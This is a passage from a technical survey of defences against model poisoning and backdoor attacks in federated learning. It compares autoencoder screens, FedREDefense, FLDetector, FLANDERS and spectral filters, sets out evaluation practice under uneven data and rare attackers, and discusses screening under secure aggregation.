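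An autoencoder can also be used just to compress data, ignoring its reconstruction error. *Fed-LSAE* (2024) encodes the activations of each client's second-to-last layer and measures how similar the codes are to those of the shared model. Since it uses the same layer as FedCAM, it probably also fails to detect changes to the last layer's weights.

*SecureFed* (Kavuri, Mhatre and colleagues, 2025) replaces the autoencoder with PCA and combines the resulting anomaly score with each client's loss on a validation dataset. With 48% of clients flipping the labels of one class, accuracy was 92.5%, compared with 84.4% for plain averaging. With 30% malicious clients, the gain was only 0.4 points. The test was very small, with 20 clients, IID data from MNIST and three rounds of training. The trust formula also gives more weight to clients that send larger updates, which seems risky when backdoor attackers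 enlarge theirs.

### Testing whether training could have produced the update

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *FedREDefense*, start from the observation that an honest update comes from training on data. The server therefore tries to find data that would produce it. For each client it keeps ten synthetic examples, which begin as random noise with blank labels. It then repeats the following procedure:

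1. It copies the current shared model and trains the copy on the ten examples for five steps.
2. It compares the resulting change in the weights, $\hat{g}$, with the client's actual update $g$.
3. It adjusts the pixels, the labels and the learning rate to bring the two closer together.

The score is the relative error that remains:

$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat{g}-g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

The server would get an error of 1 by predicting no change at all. Honest clients' errors typically lay between 0 and 0.3 and attackers' between 0.7 and 1.0, so Xie and colleagues set a fixed cutoff of 0.6. The server permanently expels any client whose error exceeds it.

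Random noise fails the test because the synthetic data has too few adjustable numbers to match it. For FashionMNIST, the ten synthetic images and their labels contain about 7,940 numbers, while the model has roughly 140,000 weights. Small adjustments to the synthetic data can therefore move $\hat{g}$ in at most 7,940 independent directions. Random noise is spread evenly over all 140,000, so to a first approximation the server can match only about 6% of its squared length. Honest updates are much easier to match because training on real images moves the weights in related ways.

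The screen needs neither clean data nor an honest majority, since it judges every update separately. In tests on three image datasets with very uneven data (α = 0.1), it caught every attacker the first time they took part and flagged no honest client. It did equally well with 72 malicious clients out of 100 and with more uneven data.

All seven attacks in these tests altered the update after training or constructed it by a formula. A client that trains normally on wrong labels passes the screen, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. When malicious clients shifted every label to the next class, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 73.0% on FashionMNIST and from 61.7% to 53.0% on CIFAR-10. The loss of 13 percentage points on FashionMNIST is substantial, although Xie and colleagues consider such attacks a minor threat compared with the others. Limiting the length of the accepted updates raised accuracy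 on FashionMNIST to 83.3% but barely helped on CIFAR-10.

Attackers who know the method can also enlarge a label-flipping update until its error just reaches the cutoff. The cutoff allowed a factor between 1 and 2, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 further, to 47.0%. A backdoor attacker who trains on images with a trigger without enlarging the update should pass for the same reason, though both backdoor attacks in the tests used a factor of 3.

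The main drawback is the amount of computation, because each adjustment of the synthetic data requires five training steps and a calculation of how the result depends on every pixel. Xie and colleagues avoid most of this work by reusing a client's examples in later rounds and stopping as soon as the error falls below the cutoff. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average from about 61 adjustments per client per round to 2.4, although a new client can need hundreds.

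### Predicting a client's next update

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, compare each client with its own past. Let $g_i^t$ be client $i$'s gradient in round $t$ and $w_t$ the shared model. If the client is honest and its data doesn't change, the gradient changes only because the model has moved:

$$g_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + H_i^t\,(w_t-w_{t-1})$$

The matrix $H_i^t$ is an averaged Hessian, which describes how fast the client's gradient changes as the weights change. The server can't compute this matrix without the client's data, so it estimates a single one for all clients from the last ten changes in the shared model and in the aggregated update. It then uses that estimate to predict each client's next gradient.

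Suppose a model has one weight, which moves from 5 to 4, and the estimated Hessian is 2. An honest client whose gradient was 8 should then send 8 + 2 × (−1) = 6. An honest client with very different data, whose gradient was 4, should send 2. Both predictions are correct if the Hessian is right, even though the clients' gradients differ. An attacker who reverses the first client's gradients sends −8 and then −6, but the prediction for the second value is −10, an error of 4.

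The method therefore tolerates honest clients with unusual gradients if their Hessians are similar. An honest client whose true Hessian is 3 instead of 2 has a prediction error of 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that sign-flipping attackers have higher expected scores than honest clients, but the proof assumes IID data.

A client's score is its prediction error as a share of the round's total, averaged over ten rounds. The server first tests whether the scores form more than one cluster. If there is only one, it accepts every client, so that it doesn't remove anyone when there are no attackers. Otherwise, it splits the clients into two groups, removes the group with the higher scores and restarts training from the beginning. By default, it starts looking for attackers in round 50, because earlier scores are unstable.

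Zhang and colleagues also tested a version without the Hessian term, which predicts that each client will send the same update again. With median aggregation on CIFAR-10, this version classified between 81% and 100% of clients correctly, compared with 87% to 100% for the full method. The term mattered much more on FEMNIST, where the simpler version classified only 26% of clients correctly under the "A Little Is Enough" attack, while the full method classified all of them correctly.

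The aggregation rule used after detection also matters. On MNIST with plain averaging, FLDetector missed three of the 28 scaling attackers (11%). The backdoor still succeeded 99.6% of the time, because each remaining attacker multiplied its update by 100. When the server used the median on CIFAR-10, FLDetector caught every scaling attacker and reduced the attack success rate from 91.2% to 2.4%.

### Forecasting all clients together

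Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, in *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, forecast every client's model at once. Their screen, FLANDERS, puts the clients' weights for round $t$ into a matrix $\Theta_t$ with one column per client and fits the relation

$$\Theta_t \approx A\,\Theta_{t-1}\,B$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the weights influence each other from one round to the next, and $B$ does the same for the clients. The server alternates between the two, solving for one while holding the other fixed. It then scores each client by the distance between its actual and forecast weights, and keeps the $k$ clients with the lowest scores. Before fitting the next forecast, the server replaces each rejected model with an earlier model from the same client or the shared model.

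For a model with $d$ weights, $A$ has $d^2$ entries. *How to Defend Against Large-scale Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) objects that this is far too large to be practical for networks with tens of millions of weights. Gabrielli and colleagues sample only 500 weights to avoid this, but the server still has too little data to determine $A$ and $B$ well. With 100 clients, the two matrices have 260,000 entries between them, and the server fits them to only 100,000 numbers, the outcomes of two rounds. A comparison with a forecast of no change, like the comparison Zhang and colleagues made, would show whether $A$ and $B$ improve the forecast.

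The experiments used 100 clients and moderately uneven data (α = 0.5) from four image datasets. Under all four attacks, with 80% of clients malicious, FLANDERS caught every attacker and excluded no honest clients. On MNIST with plain averaging, it raised accuracy from 11–21% to 75–84%.

With 20% malicious clients, FLANDERS had the same perfect scores against three attacks but failed against the fourth, the Fang attack, which pushes the aggregated update as far as it can from its honest value. FLANDERS caught 13% of these attackers on MNIST and 58% on CIFAR-10. Picking clients at random would have caught 20%, so on MNIST the attackers were more predictable than the honest clients.

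Gabrielli and colleagues say that FLANDERS doesn't need the number of attackers, but their results suggest that their experiments used it. Precision and recall are equal in every test, including those where FLANDERS misclassified clients. This happens when the server excludes exactly as many clients as there are attackers. The results show that FLANDERS can rank clients well, but not that a server could choose $k$ without knowing the number of attackers.

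FLANDERS can also forecast updates only for clients that took part in the previous round. For the others, the server uses the distance from the shared model instead. If the server selects a tenth of the clients at random each round, this applies to about 90% of those selected. An attacker who knows which weights the server samples can send exactly the forecast values for those weights. In a test with 20 clients on CIFAR-10, this attack reduced accuracy to 10% with FLANDERS, compared with 25% for plain averaging.

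### Head-to-head results

Zhang and colleagues compared FLDetector with the 2020 VAE screen on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, with 28% of clients malicious. They gave the VAE a considerable advantage by using the clients' combined data as its clean dataset. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 with median aggregation. "Length only" is a version of FLDetector that scores clients by the length of their updates. In the distributed backdoor attack, different attackers plant the four parts of the trigger. In this paper, "A Little Is Enough" is also a backdoor attack, and the attackers trim their updates to avoid detection.

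| Attack | VAE: recall | VAE: false positives | Length only: recall | Length only: false positives | FLDetector: recall | FLDetector: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang | 11% | 40% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Scaling | 11% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Distributed backdoor | 14% | 0% | 89% | 1% | 100% | 0% |
| A Little Is Enough | 71% | 10% | 82% | 67% | 93% | 15% |

Across all datasets, attacks and aggregation rules, FLDetector classified more clients correctly than the VAE in 42 of 48 tests. The VAE did better in two, and they tied in four. A few entries in the paper's tables contradict each other, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact count.

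The VAE's failure against the scaling attack is surprising, because an update multiplied by 100 should have a very large reconstruction error. The cutoff, which was set at the mean error, may explain it. If three attackers had errors more than 25 times as large as the other attackers', they would raise the mean above the others' errors. The server would then catch only three of the 28 attackers and exclude no honest clients, which matches the table. The length-only version used FLDetector's clustering and ten-round average, and it did at least as well as the VAE in all 12 scaling tests. Some of its lead may therefore come from the better cutoff.

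The results are still evidence against the VAE screen as published. Two other groups had already got weaker results from it than Li and colleagues reported, and this third group gave it nearly ideal training data. However, all three groups were promoting a competing method.

FLDetector's results look much worse in other papers. Xie and colleagues tested it with more uneven data and plain averaging. It caught nearly all attackers under the Fang, scaling and distributed backdoor attacks, but none under the other four. One of those four, MPAF, pulls the shared model towards a fixed random model in every round. On all three datasets, FLDetector flagged every honest client and no MPAF attackers. They explain that some malicious updates are more consistent over time than honest ones, especially when data is uneven.

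The Fang attack appears in all three papers, which makes it possible to compare FLDetector's recall on CIFAR-10 with plain averaging:

| Tested by | Malicious clients | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 28%, always the same | 100% | 10% |
| Xie and colleagues | 28%, always the same | 100% | 8% |
| Gabrielli and colleagues | 20%, drawn afresh each round | 22% | about 20% |

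In Gabrielli and colleagues' tests, every client is malicious in about a fifth of the rounds. FLDetector's average over ten rounds can't tell the clients apart, so it does no better than chance. A real attacker who has compromised certain phones or hospitals would probably keep using them, which is closer to the other two set-ups. But an attacker who knows about FLDetector might prefer to rotate which clients attack.

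None of these papers compares a VAE with DnC. Zhang and colleagues tested the VAE screen, and Gabrielli and colleagues tested DnC. FLDetector appears in both papers, but using it to rank the VAE screen against DnC would be misleading because its recall varies so much with the set-up. Gabrielli and colleagues report DnC's results only for 80% malicious clients, where any method that relies on an honest majority must fail. DnC alone left MNIST models at 11–21% accuracy, and running FLANDERS before it raised this to 85–89%.

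Wan and colleagues removed the spectral filter and the autoencoder in turn from the same system, and of these experiments, theirs comes closest to comparing the two approaches directly. The results favour the spectral filter, at least over a plain autoencoder that repairs updates.

### Why a low error doesn't show that an update is honest

A malicious update can get a low reconstruction error in several ways.

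The simplest way for an attacker to evade a reconstruction screen is to stay close to the average update. With PCA, an update's reconstruction error is at most its squared distance from the mean, because the error is the part of that squared distance that the learned subspace leaves unexplained. Suppose honest updates lie about 10 units from the mean and PCA leaves 4% of the squared distance unexplained, so their error is about 4. A malicious update within 2 units of the mean then also has an error of at most 4, even if it points in a direction that no honest client has used. FedREDefense avoids this weakness by dividing the error by the update's squared length, although this could also raise the scores of honest clients whose updates are short and noisy.

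Uneven data makes the problem worse, because the detector has to reproduce a wider variety of honest updates. Suppose a surrogate vector has 1,000 coordinates. If 30 components are enough to describe the honest clients, PCA removes 3% of the squared length of an update in a random direction, so the update stands out. If 300 are needed, PCA removes 30%. A nonlinear autoencoder can also combine familiar parts into something new, as An and Cho's VAE did with the digit 1.

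Replacing the error with a probability doesn't solve this problem. In a standard Gaussian distribution with 1,000 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but almost every random draw lies about 32 units away from it. A vector at the centre would therefore score better than any genuine sample, despite being unlike all of them. A VAE's KL term has a similar weakness, since it doesn't penalise a code whose mean is exactly zero.

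Finally, a harmful update can still be normal as a vector. FedREDefense tests whether an update is reproducible, and label-flipping clients pass because they did train on data. FLDetector tests whether an update is predictable, and MPAF attackers pass because they consistently pursue the wrong goal.

### The five approaches side by side

| Approach | Clean data needed | What it catches | What it misses | When attackers are many |
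|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE screen | A public dataset for the same task | Strong noise and sign-flipping; enlarged backdoor updates in some tests | Updates close to the honest average; most scaling attackers in some of Zhang and colleagues' tests | Worked with 50% attackers in Li and colleagues' tests |
| Plain autoencoder, as in the four-pronged defence | None; it trains on updates accepted earlier | Small distortions, which it repairs | Attacks that resemble updates accepted earlier | Needs an honest majority; the whole defence kept 71.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 48% attackers |
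| Synthetic-data reconstruction (FedREDefense) | None | Updates altered after training or built by a formula | Label flipping, and probably backdoors without much enlargement | Worked with 72% attackers |
| Prediction over time (FLDetector, FLANDERS) | None, but clients must take part regularly | Clients whose updates don't follow from earlier ones | Attackers who behave consistently; for FLDetector, also attackers who take turns | FLDetector weakened beyond 20% to 30% in its own tests; FLANDERS worked with 80% when the server excluded the right number |
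| Spectral filter | None, but usually an estimate of the number of attackers or of the honest variance | Attackers who cause much of the round's variation | Updates within the honest clients' normal variation | Fails when attackers reach half of the round |

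## Testing a screen: uneven data, rare attackers and attackers who adapt

FLDetector's recall against the Fang attack ranged from 22% to 100% depending on who ran the test, so a single recall figure is a poor reason to trust a screen. A convincing evaluation varies how uneven the honest clients' data is, how many clients attack and what the attackers know. Published evaluations of VAE screens cover only part of this range of conditions.

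### Simulating uneven data

Many researchers simulate label skew by drawing each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution. With $C$ classes, the density of a mix $(p_1,\dots,p_C)$ is proportional to $\prod_c p_c^{\alpha-1}$. At α = 1 every mix is equally likely. The parameter is hard to picture, so it helps to work out how often two random examples from the same client belong to the same class. On average, the probability is

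$$\frac{\alpha+1}{C\alpha+1}$$

With ten classes and α = 0.1 this is 0.55, the same as for a client with 1.8 equally common classes. Splitting each class among many clients in Dirichlet proportions gives almost the same mixes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, used α = 0.5 for the half of their benchmark with uneven data, which tested 15 attacks against 17 defences. The table compares this with other experiments.

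| α | Equivalent number of equally common classes, out of ten | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | FedREDefense, SpectralKrum |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | The CIFAR-10 measurements in *Coward* |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | FLANDERS, the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | The "practical settings" of *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* |
| 1 | 5.5 | FedCLEAN |

Papers that all describe their data as non-IID can therefore mean anything from about two classes per client to more than five.

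Another scheme, from the paper that introduced the Fang attack, divides the clients into one group per class. Each training example goes to the group for its own class with probability $q$, and otherwise to one of the other groups at random. With ten classes, $q=0.1$ gives IID data, while at $q=0.9$ almost all of a client's data comes from one class.

To simulate quantity skew, researchers give the clients datasets of different sizes, as in one of FedCLEAN's two splits. Dataset size affects a screen because it changes the length of honest updates. If every client makes five passes over its data in batches of ten, a client with 400 examples takes 200 training steps and a client with 40 takes 20. A malicious client can also exaggerate its number of examples to gain weight in the average, and a test with datasets of equal size can't reveal either problem.

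Raj P V and colleagues found that most studies use a single non-IID setting, usually a simple label skew on images, although the same defence can behave very differently under another split. They recommend varying the Dirichlet parameter, combining several kinds of skew and letting the data change over time.

### What skew does to defences

Uneven data helps attackers who imitate honest clients much more than those who send random noise. In the benchmark's MNIST tests, where clients sent one gradient per round, average accuracy across the defences under random noise was 58.0% with IID data and 66.2% with non-IID data. Under Min-Max, an attack whose updates stay within the spread of the honest ones, it was 87.2% with IID data but only 27.6% with non-IID data. Skew alone can't explain that drop, because accuracy without an attack fell only from 96.9% to 93.7%. Honest updates differ more when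 data is uneven, so the attacker's updates can deviate further while staying within their spread.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr saw the same trend on MNIST and Purchase, where every attack they tested did more damage as they increased the skew by raising $q$ from 0.1 to 0.9.

The next table shows average accuracy under the benchmark's model-poisoning attacks, which alter the updates directly. FLTrust weights each client's update by how similar it is to one that the server computes from a small clean dataset.

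| Defence | MNIST, one gradient per round: IID | Non-IID | CIFAR-10, one gradient per round: IID | Non-IID | CIFAR-10, several local steps: IID | Non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71.2% | 47.0% | 57.4% | 51.1% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 70.3% | 46.0% | 67.1% | 46.0% | 73.6% | 71.5% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% | 71.4% | 61.0% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| FLAME | 94.4% | 55.0% | 74.6% | 51.7% | 75.3% | 68.0% |
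| DnC | 95.1% | 66.1% | 75.2% | 52.3% | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% | 75.4% | 69.3% | 72.7% | 70.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence is available for non-IID data. That seems too general. When clients took several local steps before each upload, as in federated averaging, DnC lost only about one point on CIFAR-10, though it still lost 23 on MNIST. Some of the other losses on CIFAR-10 come from the skew in the data itself. With one gradient per round and no attack, skew lowered average accuracy across the defences from 74.7% to 63.0%.

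FLTrust was the most stable when clients sent single gradients, probably because its clean dataset came from the same distribution as the clients' data. The 2020 VAE screen had a similar advantage in its own tests. But none of the benchmark's 17 defences uses an autoencoder, so we can't tell from the benchmark how a VAE would have done.

There are only isolated results for VAE screens, such as FedCAM missing half of the sign-flipping attackers when each client had two classes. A more useful test would run one detector against one attack at α = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 and on IID data, and report recall, false positive rate and AUC for each setting. The AUC doesn't depend on the cutoff, so it would show whether skew had stopped the scores from separating attackers from honest clients or had only moved them past a badly chosen cutoff.

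### How many clients an attacker controls

Papers on VAE defences typically make 10% to 50% of clients malicious. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that such shares are unrealistic for networks of phones. Google's Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million compromised devices. Based on surveys and discussions with experts, they estimate a realistic maximum of 0.1% for attackers who can only tamper with training data, and 0.01% for attackers who control the updates themselves, which requires breaking into the device. At their estimate of about $25 per phone, compromising 0.01% of Gboard's installations would cost $2.5 million before any running costs.

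*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* assumes 1% to 10%, which is up to a thousand times higher. Both ranges are judgements about what an attacker could afford rather than counts of attackers in a deployed system.

The main disagreement is about fake clients. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, point out that an attacker can simulate phones in software on a laptop instead of compromising real ones. In the earlier paper, Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator already blocks fake accounts. Two of the four worked at Google, which has the means to do so, but a smaller operator with open registration can't safely assume this. In a consortium of ten hospitals, a single compromised member is 10% of the clients, though Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such a compromise unlikely where contracts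 bind the members and professionals maintain their software.

Even very small shares can do damage when the server simply averages the updates:

| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of clients poison their data | 0.01% of clients manipulate their updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Plain averaging's ten-point loss on FEMNIST is substantial, although Shejwalkar and colleagues call the method highly robust based on these results. They make a stronger case for simple defences. With 1% of clients malicious, robust aggregation rules lost less than one point in most settings, and limiting the length of each update worked as well as more complicated rules. Capping the amount of data each client contributes was also highly effective against poisoned data. A VAE screen for a phone network therefore has to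 do better than a length limit, which takes almost no computation.

These experiments cover only untargeted attacks. The word-prediction test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, in which eight of the 80,000 clients (0.01%) were attackers, is more relevant to backdoors.

Random selection also limits what attackers can do. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* gives the example of a server that draws ten of 100 clients per round. To have at least four malicious clients in 99% of rounds, the attacker would need to control 71 clients. But even with only ten malicious clients, four or more would be drawn together about once in 120 rounds, and an enlarged backdoor update may need only one round to work.

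A defence's performance can also change with the share of attackers, which a test at a single share would miss. *XFED* (2026) tested an attack whose malicious clients don't cooperate, with 10,000 clients, 1% of them drawn each round. Against SignGuard, which filters updates by their length and the signs of their coordinates, the paper's measure of damage rose from 22.5 with 5% attackers to 73.2 with 20%. In a smaller simulation, FoolsGold, which penalises clients with similar updates, did badly against a few attackers, better against more, and worse again at the highest shares.

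### Why most exclusions can be mistakes

Suppose that two of 100 clients are malicious, and that a screen has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. On average it excludes 1.9 attackers and 4.9 honest clients, so only 28% of the excluded clients are guilty. In general, if a share π of clients is malicious, the guilty share of the excluded clients is

$$\frac{\text{recall}\times\pi}{\text{recall}\times\pi+\text{false positive rate}\times(1-\pi)}$$

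| Malicious clients | Guilty among those excluded (recall 95%, false positive rate 5%) | False positive rate at which half would be guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 89% | 41% |
| 10% | 68% | 11% |
| 2% | 28% | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.095% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.0095% |

The same screen looks excellent in a typical paper but flags mostly honest clients in a large deployment. SURA's published rates are much better than those in the example. If those rates held, about 54% of the clients it excluded would be attackers when attackers made up 2% of all clients, but only 5% when they made up 0.1%.

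The effect of a 5% false positive rate depends on what the server does with the updates it flags. Leaving a random 5% of honest updates out of one average does little harm. Permanently expelling flagged clients, as FedREDefense does, would be far worse, because an honest client that took part in 20 rounds would have a 64% chance of expulsion if the errors were independent.

Rare attackers also mean most rounds are clean. If 0.1% of clients are malicious and the server draws 50 per round, about 95% of rounds contain no attacker. This is the worst setting for rules that always exclude someone, such as FedCAM's mean cutoff.

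Very low false positive rates take a lot of data to measure. If a screen flags none of 3,000 independent honest updates, one can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below 0.1%. Updates from the same client in successive rounds aren't independent, so a test that relies on them needs more than 3,000.

### What the attacker knows

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr distinguish between attackers who know the honest clients' updates, the server's defence, both or neither. An attacker who doesn't know the honest updates can still estimate them by training honestly on the compromised clients' data.

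Their attacks search for the most harmful update that still lies within the normal spread of honest updates, or that a defence known to the attacker would still accept. Most tests of VAE screens use crude attacks instead. The table shows how many percentage points the strongest of their attacks reduced accuracy by at each level of attacker knowledge, with 20% of clients malicious. Without an attack, accuracy was 67.6% for Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10 (with AlexNet) and 86.6% for DnC on FEMNIST.

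| The attacker knows | Multi-Krum, CIFAR-10, IID | DnC, FEMNIST, non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| Honest updates and the defence | 36.8 | 78.6 |
| Honest updates only | 30.8 | 79.3 |
| The defence only | 35.3 | 12.7 |
| Neither | 31.7 | 11.7 |

The best earlier attack, "A Little Is Enough", had lowered Multi-Krum's accuracy by 20.5 points. Keeping the defence secret barely helped in either column. Attackers who knew neither the defence nor the honest updates still cut Multi-Krum's accuracy by nearly half.

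*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* argues that real attackers can't see the honest updates. They would have to wait for the slowest honest client before computing their own update, and could miss the deadline. If so, the most realistic strong opponent is an attacker who knows the defence but not the honest updates, and DnC's loss of 12.7 points is a fairer estimate than 79.3. The worst case, where the attacker sees those updates, is still worth testing because it shows how much a system's safety depends on keeping them secret.

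An attacker's knowledge of a VAE screen can range from knowing that the server uses an autoencoder to having a copy of it, along with the cutoff rule and the positions of the sampled weights. Developers should test the screen against several of these levels of knowledge, because if it works only while the sampled positions stay secret, they need a plan for when those positions leak.

### Recent attacks, and what they mean for autoencoders

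Newer attacks often spread the damage over many rounds. Xie and colleagues, who also developed FedREDefense, noticed that the changes made by earlier attacks partly cancel out between rounds. In a test on MNIST, Fang attackers reversed the direction of more than 40% of the coordinates from one round to the next late in training. Xie and colleagues' own attack, PoisonedFL, keeps pushing the model in one direction and makes smaller changes when the server seems to be filtering them out. The attackers don't know which defence is in use or anything about honest clients' data.

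In tests by Xie and colleagues, PoisonedFL broke all eight defences and in many cases reduced the model to random guessing. Its consistency from round to round also undermines FLDetector. Xie and colleagues then designed a detector for PoisonedFL and evaded it with a small change to the attack that hardly reduced the damage. The 2020 VAE screen is also vulnerable to a steady push of this kind, because it keeps no record of earlier rounds.

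Defences that combine several methods are still vulnerable to new attacks. In *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a server that chooses among several aggregation rules without knowing the number of attackers or their strategy. It held up well against existing attacks, even with many poisoned updates. But their new attack, Trapsetter, lowered accuracy by a further 8–10% compared with other recent attacks. They conclude that existing defences should not be considered secure.

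There is less direct evidence about autoencoders. *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* (2025) compares an autoencoder screen with knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of others. Against plain data poisoning, the autoencoder brought the system closer to its normal performance. It did less well against two stealthier attacks, while distillation was less sensitive to stealth because it doesn't need to identify the attacker. This is consistent with the VAE screen's poor recall against the Fang attack on CIFAR-10, although that attack wasn't designed to fool an autoencoder. An attack built around the VAE's own reconstruction error would probably evade the screen at least as well.

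### A checklist for testing a screen

1. **A run without attackers.** Report the false positive rate, and compare the model's accuracy with plain averaging. Such a run exposed the flaw in FedCAM's mean cutoff.

2. **Several attacker shares.** Include a single attacker, about 2%, 10% and 30%, with random selection in each round. FedNIA's tests, with 2% to 20%, come closer to this than those of the 2020 VAE screen, which started at 20%. The timing should vary too. Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025), in *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, found that attackers did the most harm when they were active throughout training or in its later rounds.

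3. **Non-IID data.** Use at least three degrees of label skew, unequal dataset sizes, and one dataset that divides naturally by user. The 2020 VAE paper did well on the last point but did not vary the degree of skew.

4. **An attacker who knows the screen.** Give the attacker a copy of the detector and its cutoff rule, and run the same attack against a simple length limit for comparison. The papers on DnC, FedREDefense and FLANDERS all include an attack tailored to their own defence, but the 2020 VAE paper doesn't.

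5. **Repeated seeds.** Change the data split, the initial weights and the choice of malicious clients each time, and report the spread of the results. In one of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tests, the same attack did 3.9 points *more* damage when the attacker knew less, even after averaging three runs, and they attribute this to chance. Averaging over the last tenth of the rounds, as *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* recommends, also avoids relying on one lucky or unlucky final round.

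6. **False positives by client group.** Report them separately for clients with rare classes, small datasets and unusual styles. If a screen excludes five unusual clients 90% of the time and the other 95 only 0.5% of the time, its overall false positive rate is still just 5%. The test should also measure the model's accuracy on those five clients' data.

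## Encrypted updates, privacy noise and large models

Screening requires the server to read each client's update, but many operators prevent this because an update can reveal a lot about the client's training data. Clients may also add noise to their updates for privacy, and a large language model's updates can be too big for the server to hold in memory.

### Masks that cancel

*Secure aggregation* lets the server learn only the sum of the clients' updates. Suppose two clients have changes of 1.0 and 1.2 for one weight. They agree on a secret random number, say 57.3. One client adds it and sends 58.3, and the other subtracts it and sends −56.1. The server adds the two messages and gets 2.2, the correct sum.

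The server can't work out who contributed what, because changes of −17.2 and 19.4 with a mask of 75.5 would have produced the same two messages. Real protocols also let the numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so every masked value is equally likely whatever the update was. With more than two clients, each pair shares a mask.

A reconstruction error computed on a masked value such as 58.3 would mostly measure the mask. The server could unmask and screen sums over small groups, but if 10% of clients are malicious, about 41% of random groups of five contain at least one attacker. *Encryptability As a Coordinate Choice* (2026) proposes a fully encrypted protocol. It calls poisoned updates "undetectable by construction" and recommends the protocol for vetted institutions with verified identities.

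In 2019, Li and colleagues wrote that their autoencoder screen also applies when clients protect their updates with additive masks. They presented only the unencrypted case and left masking to a later version of the paper. Their 2020 paper doesn't cover masking either.

As described, the method can't work under masking, because the score needs each client's own weights. Weighting clients by their credit scores is also a problem, because unequal weights stop the masks from cancelling. Even if the server knew that the first client should get a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1, it would compute 0.9 × 58.3 − 0.1 × 56.1 = 46.86 instead of the correct 1.02.

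Clients could send the short surrogate vector unmasked and mask only the full update. That would expose thousands of weights per client, and an attacker could pair an honest surrogate with a malicious update unless the protocol checked that the two matched. Li and colleagues made the same claim about trusted hardware, and it holds there because the hardware can decrypt each update and screen it normally.

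### Scoring encrypted updates

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Comparisons and other nonlinear steps require much more computation, so recent schemes split the work between servers.

In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) use two servers to compute the cosine similarity of two encrypted gradients of length 1. The first server multiplies the gradients coordinate by coordinate and adds random noise to the products. The second helps to decrypt the noisy products and returns their sum, and the first then subtracts the total noise. If the similarity is 0.8 and the noise adds up to 13.5, the second server sees only 14.3. Privacy depends on a trusted key centre and on the two servers not colluding, and a malicious server could still falsify the result.

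Wu and colleagues also found a serious flaw in ShieldFL, an earlier two-server scheme that added the same noise to every gradient. Anyone who knows one gradient and sees its noisy version can subtract one from the other to find the noise, and then recover everyone else's gradients.

*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) multiplies all updates by one secret number $r$. The servers decrypt only quantities scaled by $r$. Scaling preserves the order of these quantities, so the servers can run rules such as Krum on them. On the largest model tested, which had 818,000 weights, PRoVeFL took about 1 second and used 0.016 GB of traffic, compared with 18 seconds and 18 GB for ELSA, an earlier two-server system.

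The traffic depends heavily on the rule. The table gives it in GB for two servers and a model of 100,000 weights.

| Clients | Length limit | FLTrust | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.026 | 0.061 | 0.110 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.132 | 0.824 | 3.220 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.263 | 2.257 | 13.030 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.527 | 5.924 | 26.180 |

Krum compares every pair of clients, so its traffic should roughly quadruple when the number of clients doubles. The last figure is therefore surprisingly low.

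Kasyap and colleagues tested neither an autoencoder nor a spectral filter. They note that PRoVeFL doesn't easily support nonlinear transformations or cutoffs that depend on the unmasked data, so an autoencoder would be difficult to add because its hidden layers are nonlinear.

A spectral filter would fit much better, because Krum's distances already contain everything it needs. Let $D_{ij}$ be the squared distance between the updates of clients $i$ and $j$, $\bar{D}_i$ the average of $D_{ij}$ over all $j$, and $\bar{D}$ the average over all pairs, counting each client's zero distance to itself. Then

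$$(u_i-\bar{u})\cdot(u_j-\bar{u}) = \tfrac12\big(\bar{D}_i+\bar{D}_j-\bar{D}-D_{ij}\big)$$

These dot products form a small matrix that the server can use to calculate every spectral score. Multiplying the updates by $r$ multiplies all the scores by $r^2$ and leaves their ranking unchanged. Divide-and-conquer needs only the ranking, so it could run on the same distances as Krum with no extra traffic. Iterated filtering with a fixed variance bound could not run on these distances unless the servers knew $r$.

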